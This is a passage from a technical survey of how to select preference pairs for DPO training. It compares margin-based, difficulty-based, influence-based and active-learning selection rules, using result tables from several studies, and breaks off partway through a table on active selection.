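Deng and colleagues first trained the three-billion-parameter model on subsets of 2,000 pairs. They used UltraFeedback, Anthropic's HH dialogues and TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts with human ratings. For TL;DR and HH, GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's chosen answers on 400 prompts each. For UltraFeedback, it compared them with the answers of an older OpenAI model. The table gives win rates in percent, not corrected for answer length.

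| Pairs used for DPO | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 70.3 | 61.5 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 87.3 | 90.7 |

Selecting by implicit margin made the model worse at summaries than it had been before DPO, and selecting by external margin did slightly worse than random selection on HH. BeeS beat random selection on all three datasets, but on HH it scored about five points below both training on the full dataset and selecting by implicit margin alone.

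On every dataset, training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins produced a worse model than no preference training. Many of these pairs probably have reversed labels. The training loss fell about as fast on them as on the pairs with the largest margins, so a developer watching only the loss wouldn't notice the problem.

On UltraFeedback, training on 2,000 random pairs worked about as well as training on all 61,135, so most of the reduction in data in this test required no selection rule. Selecting pairs with BeeS scored about eight points higher than selecting them at random.

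### One tenth of UltraFeedback

The main experiment used 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the dataset, and larger models. Deng and colleagues trained two versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a base model that they had first fine-tuned on example answers and Meta's instruction-tuned model ("Instruct"). They trained each on the original UltraFeedback pairs and on a variant with answers from Llama 3 Instruct. For that variant, an older reward model, PairRM, scored five answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed the pair. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on a similar variant with its own answers.

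The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. "Low-gap" pairs are those whose two answers are about equally predictable to the model. Some researchers consider these pairs more informative.

| Pairs used for DPO | Base, original pairs | Instruct, original pairs | Base, Llama answers | Instruct, Llama answers | Mistral, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 | 17.1 |
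| Full dataset | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 | 18.0 |
| Random | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 | 19.4 |
| Low-gap | 13.9 | 28.2 | 11.1 | 35.0 | 13.3 |
| External margin | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 | – |
| Implicit margin | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 | – |
| Sum of margins (DM-ADD) | 18.6 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 36.0 | 23.7 |
| BeeS (DM-MUL) | 19.5 | 28.3 | 21.7 | 36.4 | 26.0 |

The abstract reports improvements of 3 to 8 points over the full dataset, but these results from the early version are more mixed. BeeS gained 8.0 points with Mistral and 4.1 with Llama Instruct on that model's own answers, but only about 2 points in each base-model run. With Llama Instruct on the original pairs, it lost 0.3 points. Its raw win rates were 1.8 to 4.0 points higher than those of full-data training in all five settings.

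The results don't completely rule out chance. Deng and colleagues didn't repeat their runs, explaining that such experiments are costly and "relatively robust". A two-point gain in one setting is weak evidence on this benchmark, but the consistent direction of the raw win rates is some evidence of a real effect.

BeeS beat random selection much more clearly, by 4.9 to 10.1 points in all five settings. In the four Llama settings, random subsets did worse than the full dataset, so shorter training can't explain why BeeS did well there. But with Mistral, even a random tenth beat the full dataset. Training on the full dataset had taught Mistral to pad its answers with web links, and their average length, links included, grew from 1,676 to 4,189. With BeeS the average length was 1,568, so a bias toward long answers doesn't explain its gain here.

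The simpler margin rules came closest to BeeS. The sum of the two margins came within about a point of BeeS in three of the four Llama settings and beat it by 1.5 points in the other. The better single margin was never more than 1.3 points behind BeeS and was once ahead. The implicit margin was better on the original pairs and the external margin was better on the Llama answers, so combining them mainly helps a developer who doesn't know which to trust. The Bayesian formula clearly beats simple addition only with Mistral, by 2.4 points, and on the TL;DR summaries.

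### Is shrinkage the reason?

If shrinkage makes the learned weights smaller without changing their direction, the model still ranks answers in the same order, and a developer could make up for the lost strength by lowering $\beta$.

Deng and colleagues' tests of other settings help to separate this effect from the removal of bad labels. On the Llama answers, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the length-controlled win rate of the Instruct model trained on the full dataset from 32.3% to 38.7%, a larger gain than selection had given at the original $\beta$. BeeS still did better at the lower $\beta$, reaching 43.7%. A weak training signal therefore explains part of full-data training's shortfall, but selection also helps in a way that lowering $\beta$ does not, probably by removing misleading pairs.

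The same tests also produced excessive inflation. With $\beta$ at 0.01 and two passes over pairs chosen by a single margin, the Llama and Mistral Instruct models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than ten points. In the Mistral run, the log-probability fell from −400 to −1,400 for the chosen answers and from −600 to −4,600 for the rejected ones, so the margin kept growing while both became far less probable. A lower learning rate or stopping after one pass prevented the collapse, which is consistent with the warning about separable data.

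### How much depends on the reward model?

On the original UltraFeedback pairs, a developer could get most of the benefit without a strong external reward model. The implicit margin alone beat full-data training by 2.0 points with the base model and 1.1 with the Instruct model, while the external margin alone fell short in both cases.

The external margin mattered more on the Llama answers, whose labels came from PairRM. Skywork is a stronger reward model than PairRM, so selecting pairs by its margins in effect checks the labels against a better model. Some of the gain on these answers may come from Skywork's better scores rather than from keeping large margins. Skywork's benchmark rank did not guarantee good selection, however. Its margins failed on HH, and Deng and colleagues attribute this to dialogues unlike those the reward model was trained on.

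An independent experiment supports selection by external margin when a larger share of the pairs is kept. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to select 64% of their UltraFeedback training pairs. They compared each trained model with the same model before preference training, using length-controlled win rates on the original AlpacaEval questions. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the win rate was 83.8% after training on the selected pairs, 78.4% with all pairs and 75.9% with randomly selected pairs. For a Qwen3 model of the same size, the rates were 69.4%, 63.9% and 64.1%.

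Zhang, Wang and colleagues did even better by scoring pairs with the model to be trained. They argue that a pair can help one model and harm another, which challenges Deng and colleagues' idea of selecting once with a small model and reusing the result. But pairs selected using margins from a small Llama model were useful for Mistral, so a reusable subset can evidently work well on average even if it isn't the best one for each model. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, go further by adjusting each pair's weight as the model changes during training.

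### One quarter of online data

Deng and colleagues also added BeeS to iterative DPO. Each of the three rounds produced 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback prompts, with five answers per prompt. Standard training used all the pairs, while the BeeS version kept 5,000. After the third round, the length-controlled win rate of the Llama Instruct model was 48.49% with BeeS and 44.51% without it. The raw win rates were 54.99% and 53.12%. These figures come from the paper's results table, as its introduction swaps the two BeeS figures. BeeS raised the base model's length-controlled win rate by 3.3 points, and both models wrote slightly shorter answers with it.

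The best and worst of five answers can still make an uninformative pair, because all five may be similar in quality when a prompt has one obvious answer or is far too hard for the model. Deng and colleagues think that dropping such pairs explains the improvement. But they did not train on 5,000 random pairs per round for comparison, so the gain could also come partly from taking fewer training steps on the model's own output. Their results show that three quarters of the online pairs were unnecessary in this setup, but not that BeeS was needed to choose the rest.

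### Other ways to combine margins

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, also use both margins but subtract the size of the implicit one from the size of the external one:

$$M_{AP} = |m_{\text{ex}}| - |m_{\text{im}}|.$$

A high score means that the reward model gives clearly different rewards to two answers that the language model hardly distinguishes, so the language model still has much to learn from the pair. With 40% of the data selected, this rule beat random selection on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model. It also beat each margin used alone.

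BeeS favors pairs with a large implicit margin, while Huang and colleagues penalize them, but the two margins measure different things. Huang and colleagues compute theirs before preference training, from the average log-probability per token, because the DPO margin is still zero at that point. A large value means the model already has a strong preference between the answers. In BeeS, a large positive value means that what a small model learned from 2,000 other pairs also supports this pair's label.

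Both rules guard against a reward model's mistakes. In one pair that Huang and colleagues examined, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model's implicit margin favored the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins would give 11.7 and make the pair look extremely valuable. Subtracting the absolute values gives a score of 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. BeeS would likely also reject this pair, because its implicit margin is strongly negative.

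*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) instead removes a pair if its margin is negative at first and falls further after a model trains on the full dataset, which suggests that the label contradicts the rest of the data. A margin can also be computed from aspect labels, as in the preference divergence score of Zhang and colleagues, who counted the aspect conflicts in UltraFeedback.

All of these rules depend on the gap between two answers, and a large gap can come from an excellent chosen answer or a terrible rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, so a pair with a mediocre chosen answer and a nonsensical rejected one may have a large margin but teach the model little. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) departs further from Deng and colleagues' principle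 by favoring pairs with small implicit margins.

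## Whether easy or difficult pairs should be kept

Selecting pairs with large margins usually means training on easy examples, because when a pair's implicit margin is large, a similar model already ranks it correctly. Easy pairs probably have correct labels, but DPO gives them little weight, so difficult pairs might teach a model more. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support both choices, partly because they define "difficult" differently. It can describe a pair that models learn late, a pair of answers that are close in quality, or a prompt that a model usually fails.

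### Pairs that models learn late

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define difficulty by how long a model takes to learn a pair. They call this the learned step:

$$\text{LS} = \min\{\,t_0 : m_t > 0.4 \text{ for all } t > t_0\,\},$$

where $m_t$ is the margin inside the DPO loss after $t$ training steps. A margin of 0.4 means that the model gives the label a probability of about 60%. The researchers followed 300 UltraFeedback pairs, none of them used for training, through 40 runs: four models of two to nine billion parameters, with ten different training subsets each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time, some almost at once and others only near the end of the run.

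Measuring the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so Gao and colleagues use validation loss instead, which takes less compute. They split the dataset in half at random, train a model on each half with DPO and compute its loss on the other half. They do this three times and use each pair's average loss as its difficulty. Within each of the four models, this average correlated with the average learned step at about 0.93.

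For a single scoring model, validation loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\, m_{\text{im}})$, which falls as the implicit margin rises, so the "easiest" pairs are those with the largest implicit margins. Deng and colleagues tested almost the same rule by selecting pairs on implicit margin alone, though their scoring model had trained on only 2,000 pairs.

Gao and colleagues tested whether difficult pairs help by training four models of seven to nine billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset from Argilla. They presented the pairs in random order, sorted from easy to difficult, or with the difficult ones left out. Models trained on the easier pairs did better on both datasets. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs, not from the order.

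Selective DPO keeps the easiest 50% of pairs in UltraFeedback and trains on those pairs from easy to difficult. The table compares its win rates, in percent, with those of ordinary DPO trained on the full dataset. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 demanding prompts.

| Benchmark | Mistral 7B, full | Mistral 7B, easiest half | Llama 3 8B, full | Llama 3 8B, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
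| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |

The abstract's "9–16%" improvement is in percentage points of raw win rate. After length correction, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer answers, which explains part of the difference.

The gains are large, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The scores for ordinary DPO come from another group's runs, and the table has no result for training on a random half of the data. The researchers also chose the 50% cut-off after experiments on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, with a reward model as judge. The improvement on Arena-Hard eases this last concern, because they did not use that benchmark to choose the cut-off.

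### Too difficult, or just mislabeled?

A pair with a reversed label also has a high validation loss, so dropping difficult pairs might simply remove labeling errors. Gao and colleagues think most of these pairs are instead beyond the model's capacity. To test this, they reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of Argilla's pairs and trained Mistral again. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs.

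Reversing the labels of difficult pairs is a limited test for labeling errors, because it could only have succeeded if most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong. The test also used the cleaner of the two datasets, while difficult pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which has known labeling faults.

In a second, more convincing test, the researchers used a reward model to identify suspicious labels in UltraFeedback, reversed them and trained on the corrected data. The length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than the gain from dropping the difficult half. The label errors that this reward model can find therefore seem to explain little of the harm. But some pairs may have no correct label because the two answers are equally good or bad. Discarding such pairs might still help, even though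 reversing their labels would not.

The capacity explanation also predicts that larger models can use more of the difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla's pairs, again from easy to difficult, with ten runs for each size. Performance peaked after 64% of the data for the smallest model and after 81% for the largest. The labels were the same for all three, so label errors alone can't account for the shift. But larger models may also be less affected by label errors, and the peaks come from curves fitted to scattered results.

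### The case for small margins

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, by Xuan Qi, Rongwu Xu and Zhijing Jin, recommends the opposite: keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. Its main argument is about gradients: among pairs that the model already orders correctly, DPO gives the most weight to those with the smallest margins. A second argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If $p = \sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the label, the entropy

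$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

is greatest at $p = 0.5$, where the margin is again zero.

Both arguments assume that no margin is negative, but the selection rule ranks pairs by signed margin, so it puts the most negative ones first. A pair with a margin of −3 ranks ahead of one with a margin of 0, even though the model assigns a 95% probability to the pair's label being wrong and the entropy is low. The negative pair has a larger weight, but that is useful only if its label is right.

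Qi, Xu and Jin computed the margins with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained with iterative DPO. They then used the selected pairs to train a different model, Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on example answers. GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent for four datasets. Tulu 3 scored 2.6 before preference training.

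| Dataset | Smallest-margin 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs, human labels) | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork (77,000) | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins beat random selection on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Differences that small could easily be chance in a single test on this benchmark, although the consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect. Much of the reduction in data again requires no selection rule, since a random tenth beat the full Skywork dataset and nearly matched the full RLHFlow dataset.

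The researchers also trained reward models on the selected pairs and tested them on RewardBench. On Chat-Hard, models trained on small-margin pairs beat those trained on random pairs for every dataset. With Skywork, for example, small-margin pairs gave 77.9% accuracy and random pairs 64.3%. On reasoning, small-margin pairs gave worse results than random pairs for three of the four datasets, and with Skywork they gave only 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the full dataset. Small-margin pairs may help a reward model learn subtle distinctions between chat answers but lack much of what it needs for reasoning.

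Tests with different amounts of selected data suggest that the pairs with the most negative margins are a problem. On SHP, a reward model trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest margins scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 71.1% for the lowest 15%. Too little data is probably not the reason, because 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, and about 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs were enough to reach 73.3%. More likely, wrong labels are concentrated among the pairs with the very lowest margins, and a larger selection dilutes them.

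Qi, Xu and Jin report that their rule also beats "SDPO", which they attribute to Gao and colleagues. But the method they describe favors pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO uses validation loss and no reward model. Qi, Xu and Jin also limited SDPO to 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues keep 50% and found that keeping too few pairs hurts performance. The comparison is therefore some evidence against favoring pairs with large margins at a 10% budget, but it doesn't test Selective DPO.

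### Distance from a target margin

Huang and colleagues try to reconcile the two positions with a score called alignment potential, $M_{AP}$. It favors pairs that are easy for a reward model and difficult for the language model.

The idea follows from the derivation of DPO. In a perfectly trained model, the margin $m$ inside the DPO loss equals the difference in true reward between the two answers. The distance between the model's current margin and that target is then a measure of how much the model still has to learn from the pair. True rewards are unknown, so Huang and colleagues use an external margin as the target. For the model's current margin, they use the average log-probability per token:

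$$\hat{m} = \beta\left(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right),$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. The score is $M_{AP} = |m_{\text{ex}}| - |\hat{m}|$.

If $\beta$ is 10 and the language model's average log-probability per token is −0.8 for the chosen answer and −0.9 for the rejected one, the language model's margin is 1. If the reward model's margin is 4, the alignment potential is 3, and the pair is worth keeping. If the averages were −0.6 and −0.95 instead, the language model's margin would be 3.5 and the alignment potential only 0.5, because the language model already separates the answers nearly as much as the reward model does. When the reward model's margin is 0.4, the alignment potential cannot exceed 0.4, however uncertain the language model is.

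When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the top 10% of pairs again, it agreed with the labels notably more often than it did for pairs selected with signed margins, so the absolute values seem to filter out some of the reward model's errors. But the constant $\beta$ needs tuning. A value near zero reduces the rule to selection by large external margin, and a very large value reduces the rule to selection by small implicit margin.

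Huang and colleagues also proved that always training on the pair furthest from its target reaches a given accuracy in less than half the steps that random sampling needs. The proof assumes that the true rewards are known and that the model has a separate parameter for every answer. It therefore supports using difficult pairs, but doesn't address the main objection to them, which is that their labels are unreliable.

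### When the reward gap is known

In real data, a small measured gap between two answers can mean that they are similar in quality, that the reward model is poor or that the label is wrong. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. The measured gap is then the true gap, so any effect of its size comes from the difference in quality between the answers.

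Under these conditions, training on easier pairs, those with larger gaps, consistently produced better models than training on harder ones. This held for reward models, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to each prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. The advantage was greatest for smaller models and persisted when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest 20% of the pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

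This is the best evidence that easy pairs are useful for more than their cleaner labels. It also agrees with the pattern Gao and colleagues found across model sizes, although they measured difficulty by validation loss, which depends on what a model can learn from the rest of the data, whereas the gap between two answers is a property of the pair.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a statistical reason to prefer pairs with large reward differences. A reward model learns from a finite sample, so the loss it minimizes differs from the loss over all possible data. They calculated that this discrepancy is smaller for pairs whose reward differences are larger and more consistent. Filtering by reward difference improved their reward models, and the conclusion also held for DPO.

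Large gaps may also help because they tend to come with good chosen answers. If so, a pair with a small gap may still be useful when both answers are excellent. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, consider the quality of the answers separately from how much they differ. On three benchmarks, models trained on the 33% of samples whose answers scored highly and varied little matched or beat models trained on the full dataset. A rule based only on the gap would discard many of these samples or mix them with pairs of equally poor answers.

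*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) studies difficult prompts rather than difficult pairs. It reports that GRPO on reasoning problems works best with problems that the model usually fails but occasionally solves. In some setups, training on these beat training on easy problems by more than 30 percentage points. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt gets the same score, as when the model always succeeds. Difficulty also doesn't make the reward for a mathematics problem less reliable, because the correct answer is known, whereas it often makes the label on a preference pair less reliable.

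### Influence on other preferences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who also tested selection by external margin, avoid choosing a definition of difficulty in advance. They estimate how training on a pair changes the model's loss on a separate validation set of preferences. The direct way would be to train once with the pair and once without it, but that would take one extra training run per pair. An influence function estimates the difference from gradients instead:

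$$\text{IF}(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(d),$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the DPO loss on pair $d$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation set. The full formula also includes the curvature of the loss, which the researchers leave out because it is too expensive to compute. A positive influence means that a small training step on the pair would lower the validation loss too.

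For DPO, the influence has two factors:

$$\text{IF}(d) = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle v,\; g_w - g_l \big\rangle.$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and $v$ is the direction in which the validation pairs push the model. The first factor is the DPO weight, which is large for difficult pairs. The second measures whether the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the validation pairs.

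An example with invented numbers shows why both factors matter. It leaves out $\beta$ and sets the second factor to 2 for a pair that agrees with the validation set and −2 for one that contradicts it. A contradictory pair with a margin of −3 then has an influence of $0.95 \times (-2) = -1.9$, while a pair that agrees and has a margin of 0 has an influence of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. If the model has already learned an agreeing pair and its margin is 3, its influence is only about 0.1. Selection by gradient weight alone would take the contradictory pair first.

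Experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggested that high influence is not what a developer wants in a preference pair. The researchers trained two small models, of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and calculated each pair's influence on 3,000 others. They divided the training pairs into thirds by influence, continued training on each third separately, and tracked the loss on 300 test pairs.

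Training on the lowest third of pairs made the models worse, as test loss rose and the average margin fell below zero. With the highest third, test loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing. A few pairs had gained very large margins while the margins of many others shrank, which is a sign of overfitting. Only the middle third steadily improved both test loss and the average margin.

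The researchers' explanation is that the validation labels are unreliable too. A pair with extremely high influence may match quirks of the validation set rather than what people generally prefer. They therefore use a truncated influence function, which keeps only pairs whose influence falls between a lower and an upper cut-off. This middle range also contains many easy pairs, because a pair the model has learned well has a weight near zero and so an influence near zero.

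### Two cheaper scores

Calculating the influence of those 5,000 pairs for the one-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on an H100, a high-end data-center chip. Zhang, Wang and colleagues replace it with two scores that need no gradients and took about five minutes. One is the implicit margin. The other, LossDiff, compares the pair's loss under the current model with its loss under a copy that has also trained on the validation set:

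$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta; d) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}}; d).$$

If the copy took one small step of size $\eta$ on the validation set, its parameters would be $\theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$, and the pair's loss would fall by about $\eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(d)$, which is $\eta$ times its influence. In practice the copy trains for much longer, so the relationship is looser. Early in training, LossDiff reached a correlation of 0.77 with influence in one model, and the implicit margin reached 0.67 in the other, but the latter correlation had dropped to 0.06 by the fifth pass over the data.

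The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both scores fall in their middle ranges. The researchers used 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs for training and another 12,227 for validation. The combined rule kept 64% of the pairs for the two larger models and 52% for Pythia, an older open model, while filtering on either score alone kept 80%. The table shows each model's win rate, in percent, on the AlpacaEval questions against the same model before preference training.

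| Pairs used for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 78.4 | 63.9 | 66.2 |
| Random | 75.9 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Largest external margins | 83.8 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| Alignment potential | 80.9 | 71.1 | – |
| Middle implicit margins | 77.3 | 63.9 | 74.4 |
| Middle LossDiff | 84.4 | 68.1 | 75.8 |
| LossDiff-IRM | 87.1 | 71.5 | 76.4 |

LossDiff-IRM did best with all three models, but it barely beat alignment potential on Qwen. Most of the benefit for the two larger models came from LossDiff. Trimming both ends of the implicit-margin ranking did not improve them on its own, perhaps because it discards clear, correctly labeled pairs along with the misleading ones.

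The comparison favors LossDiff-IRM in some respects. The method uses the validation set as additional information, though adding those pairs to the training data didn't help. The researchers tuned the method's cut-offs, and they plot the effect of the cut-offs on the same benchmarks they use for the final comparison. They call the win rates length-controlled, but they only told the judge to ignore length and did not apply AlpacaEval 2's statistical correction, so longer answers could account for part of any gain in the table.

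Training only on the pairs that LossDiff-IRM had dropped gave win rates of 61.2% for Llama and 58.3% for Qwen, well below the full dataset but above the 50% that would mean no improvement. As a group, then, the dropped pairs are poor training data but not harmful. When the researchers reversed 40% of the validation labels, selection lost most of its advantage but still beat full-data training on Llama, by 80.4% to 78.4%, so the method doesn't need a clean validation set.

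### Does a pair's value depend on the model?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a preference pair may benefit one model and harm another. Both factors of the influence function depend on the model by construction. The pairs that LossDiff-IRM selected also overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families.

Less overlap between selections doesn't prove that one model's good pairs harm another. The researchers got more direct evidence by selecting 64% of the pairs using GPT-4's scores, which gave every model the same subset. On AlpacaEval, this subset raised Llama's win rate by 2.7 points and left Qwen's unchanged. On Vicuna-Bench, it raised Llama's by 6.6 points and lowered Qwen's by 10, but that benchmark has only 80 questions.

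Other experiments found more agreement between models. Gao and colleagues found that models from different families learned pairs in a similar order. When they used a three-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for training a seven-billion-parameter model, the ranking still helped, though slightly less than the larger model's own. Qi, Xu and Jin selected Skywork pairs with three different scoring models, and the resulting reward models scored between 74.9% and 75.9% on RewardBench.

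These findings are compatible if models largely agree on which pairs are difficult but differ in how many difficult pairs they can use. A developer could then rank a dataset once with a small model and choose a separate cut-off for each model they train. That would lose some accuracy compared with ranking the dataset for each model. No study has yet tested the stronger claim, that many individual pairs help one model and harm another, by training models on each other's selections.

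### Which contradictions remain

The rules differ in what they measure and in which model does the measuring.

| Work | What the rule measures | Scoring model | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss | Model to be trained, after DPO on half the data | Lowest 50% |
| Qi, Xu and Jin | Signed implicit margin | Separate model, already aligned | Smallest 10% |
| Huang and colleagues | External margin minus the model's own | Reward model and untrained language model | Largest 40% |
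| Wibisono and colleagues | True reward gap | Oracle | Largest 20% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | LossDiff and implicit margin | Model to be trained, after a short DPO run | Middle 52–64% |

Several apparent contradictions come from these definitions. Huang and colleagues favor pairs that are difficult for the language model, but they also require a large external margin, so they agree with Wibisono and colleagues that the two answers should clearly differ in quality. They measure their small implicit margin on a model before preference training, while Gao and colleagues measure their large one on a model that has learned from similar pairs. A developer could reasonably want a label that the rest of the data supports, on a distinction that the model doesn't yet make. The success of difficult problems in GRPO is compatible with these findings, because a difficult problem can have a perfectly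 reliable reward.

The conflict between Gao and colleagues and Qi, Xu and Jin remains unresolved. Apart from averaging, both groups rank pairs by the same quantity, but they keep opposite ends of the ranking. Differences between their scoring models may explain some of the conflict. Gao and colleagues' model learned from the other half of the same dataset, so a negative margin means that a pair contradicts the dataset's own labels. Qi, Xu and Jin used an already aligned model that had learned its preferences elsewhere, so a negative margin might reflect a different standard rather than an error.

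The evidence for keeping easy pairs is currently stronger. In Deng and colleagues' experiments on the original UltraFeedback pairs, the tenth with the largest implicit margins beat a random tenth by 7.0 points with both Llama models. Qi, Xu and Jin gained 0.9 points by selecting the smallest margins on their version of the dataset. Deng and colleagues also trained on the most negative margins, which made the model worse than it was before training. Qi, Xu and Jin's results do provide some evidence for keeping difficult pairs. SDPO is the only one of their five baselines that favors large margins by their description, and it did no better than random selection in length-controlled win rate on any of the four datasets. But SDPO also takes a reward model's uncertainty into account, so this does not directly test selecting the largest margins in their own ranking.

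It is also unclear why the most difficult pairs do harm. A pair can have a high validation loss because its label is wrong, because its answers are too similar to rank, or because the distinction between them is beyond the model's capacity. The remedy is to correct the label in the first case, drop the pair in the second and save it for a larger model in the third, but a single overall label isn't enough to determine which case applies.

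## When random choice does as well, and when training costs general ability

The selection rules compared so far rank pairs that already have two answers and a label. In online training, a developer can choose earlier, before collecting labels or even generating answers. Active learning means choosing which examples to label, and active preference learning applies this idea to preference pairs. Choosing takes time and computing power, so it is worthwhile only if the chosen pairs improve a model clearly more than the same number of random ones.

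### Choosing pairs before they have labels

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) adapts active learning to DPO. In each round, the current model writes two answers to each of several thousand prompts, a rule scores the pairs, and GPT-4 labels only the 128 highest-scoring pairs. Training then restarts from the model's original parameters, using all the labels collected so far.

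They tried two scores. The first is the entropy of the model's answers to a prompt, estimated from $N$ sampled answers:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y^{(n)} \mid x).$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers, as it would for a request to write a story about the Moon. The second score is the absolute value of the implicit margin, because neither answer has been labeled as chosen yet.

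Muldrew and colleagues argue that DPO makes a large correction when the model confidently prefers one answer and the label contradicts it. But the correction is small when the label agrees, so pairs with large margins get more weight on average than pairs with margins near zero only if the label contradicts the model more than half the time. Resetting the model before training also returns every margin to zero. Choosing pairs with large margins may instead work because their answers probably differ clearly, which makes the labels more reliable.

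In tests on two models with fewer than a billion parameters, selecting by margin did help. On film reviews, the win rate after 256 labels was 82%, compared with 76% for random choice, but the lead shrank to two points after 768 labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, the lead was four points after 512 labels. These figures are averages over nine runs. Selecting by entropy alone did little better than random choice.

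### Twenty times as long for no consistent gain

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested both scores together on newer models. Their version of online DPO repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each prompt, and form candidate pairs from them.
3. Choose which pairs to label.
4. Have a judge pick the better answer in each chosen pair.
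5. Update the model on these pairs with DPO, keeping the reference model fixed.

The two methods used the same number of labels and differed only in the third step. Random selection drew pairs by chance, while active selection kept the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins.

The researchers used Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and first fine-tuned each on example answers. They took 10,000 examples each from UltraFeedback and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's HH dataset. The judges were DeBERTa (an older, weak reward model), Skywork (a strong one), Beaver (chosen as a safety judge) and three sizes of GPT-5. The researchers used the same judge to label the training pairs and to measure the trained model's win rate against the model from before preference training.

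The table shows some of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, most of them averaged over three runs. Win rates are in percent. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy, in points, on seven multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and reading.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
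| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
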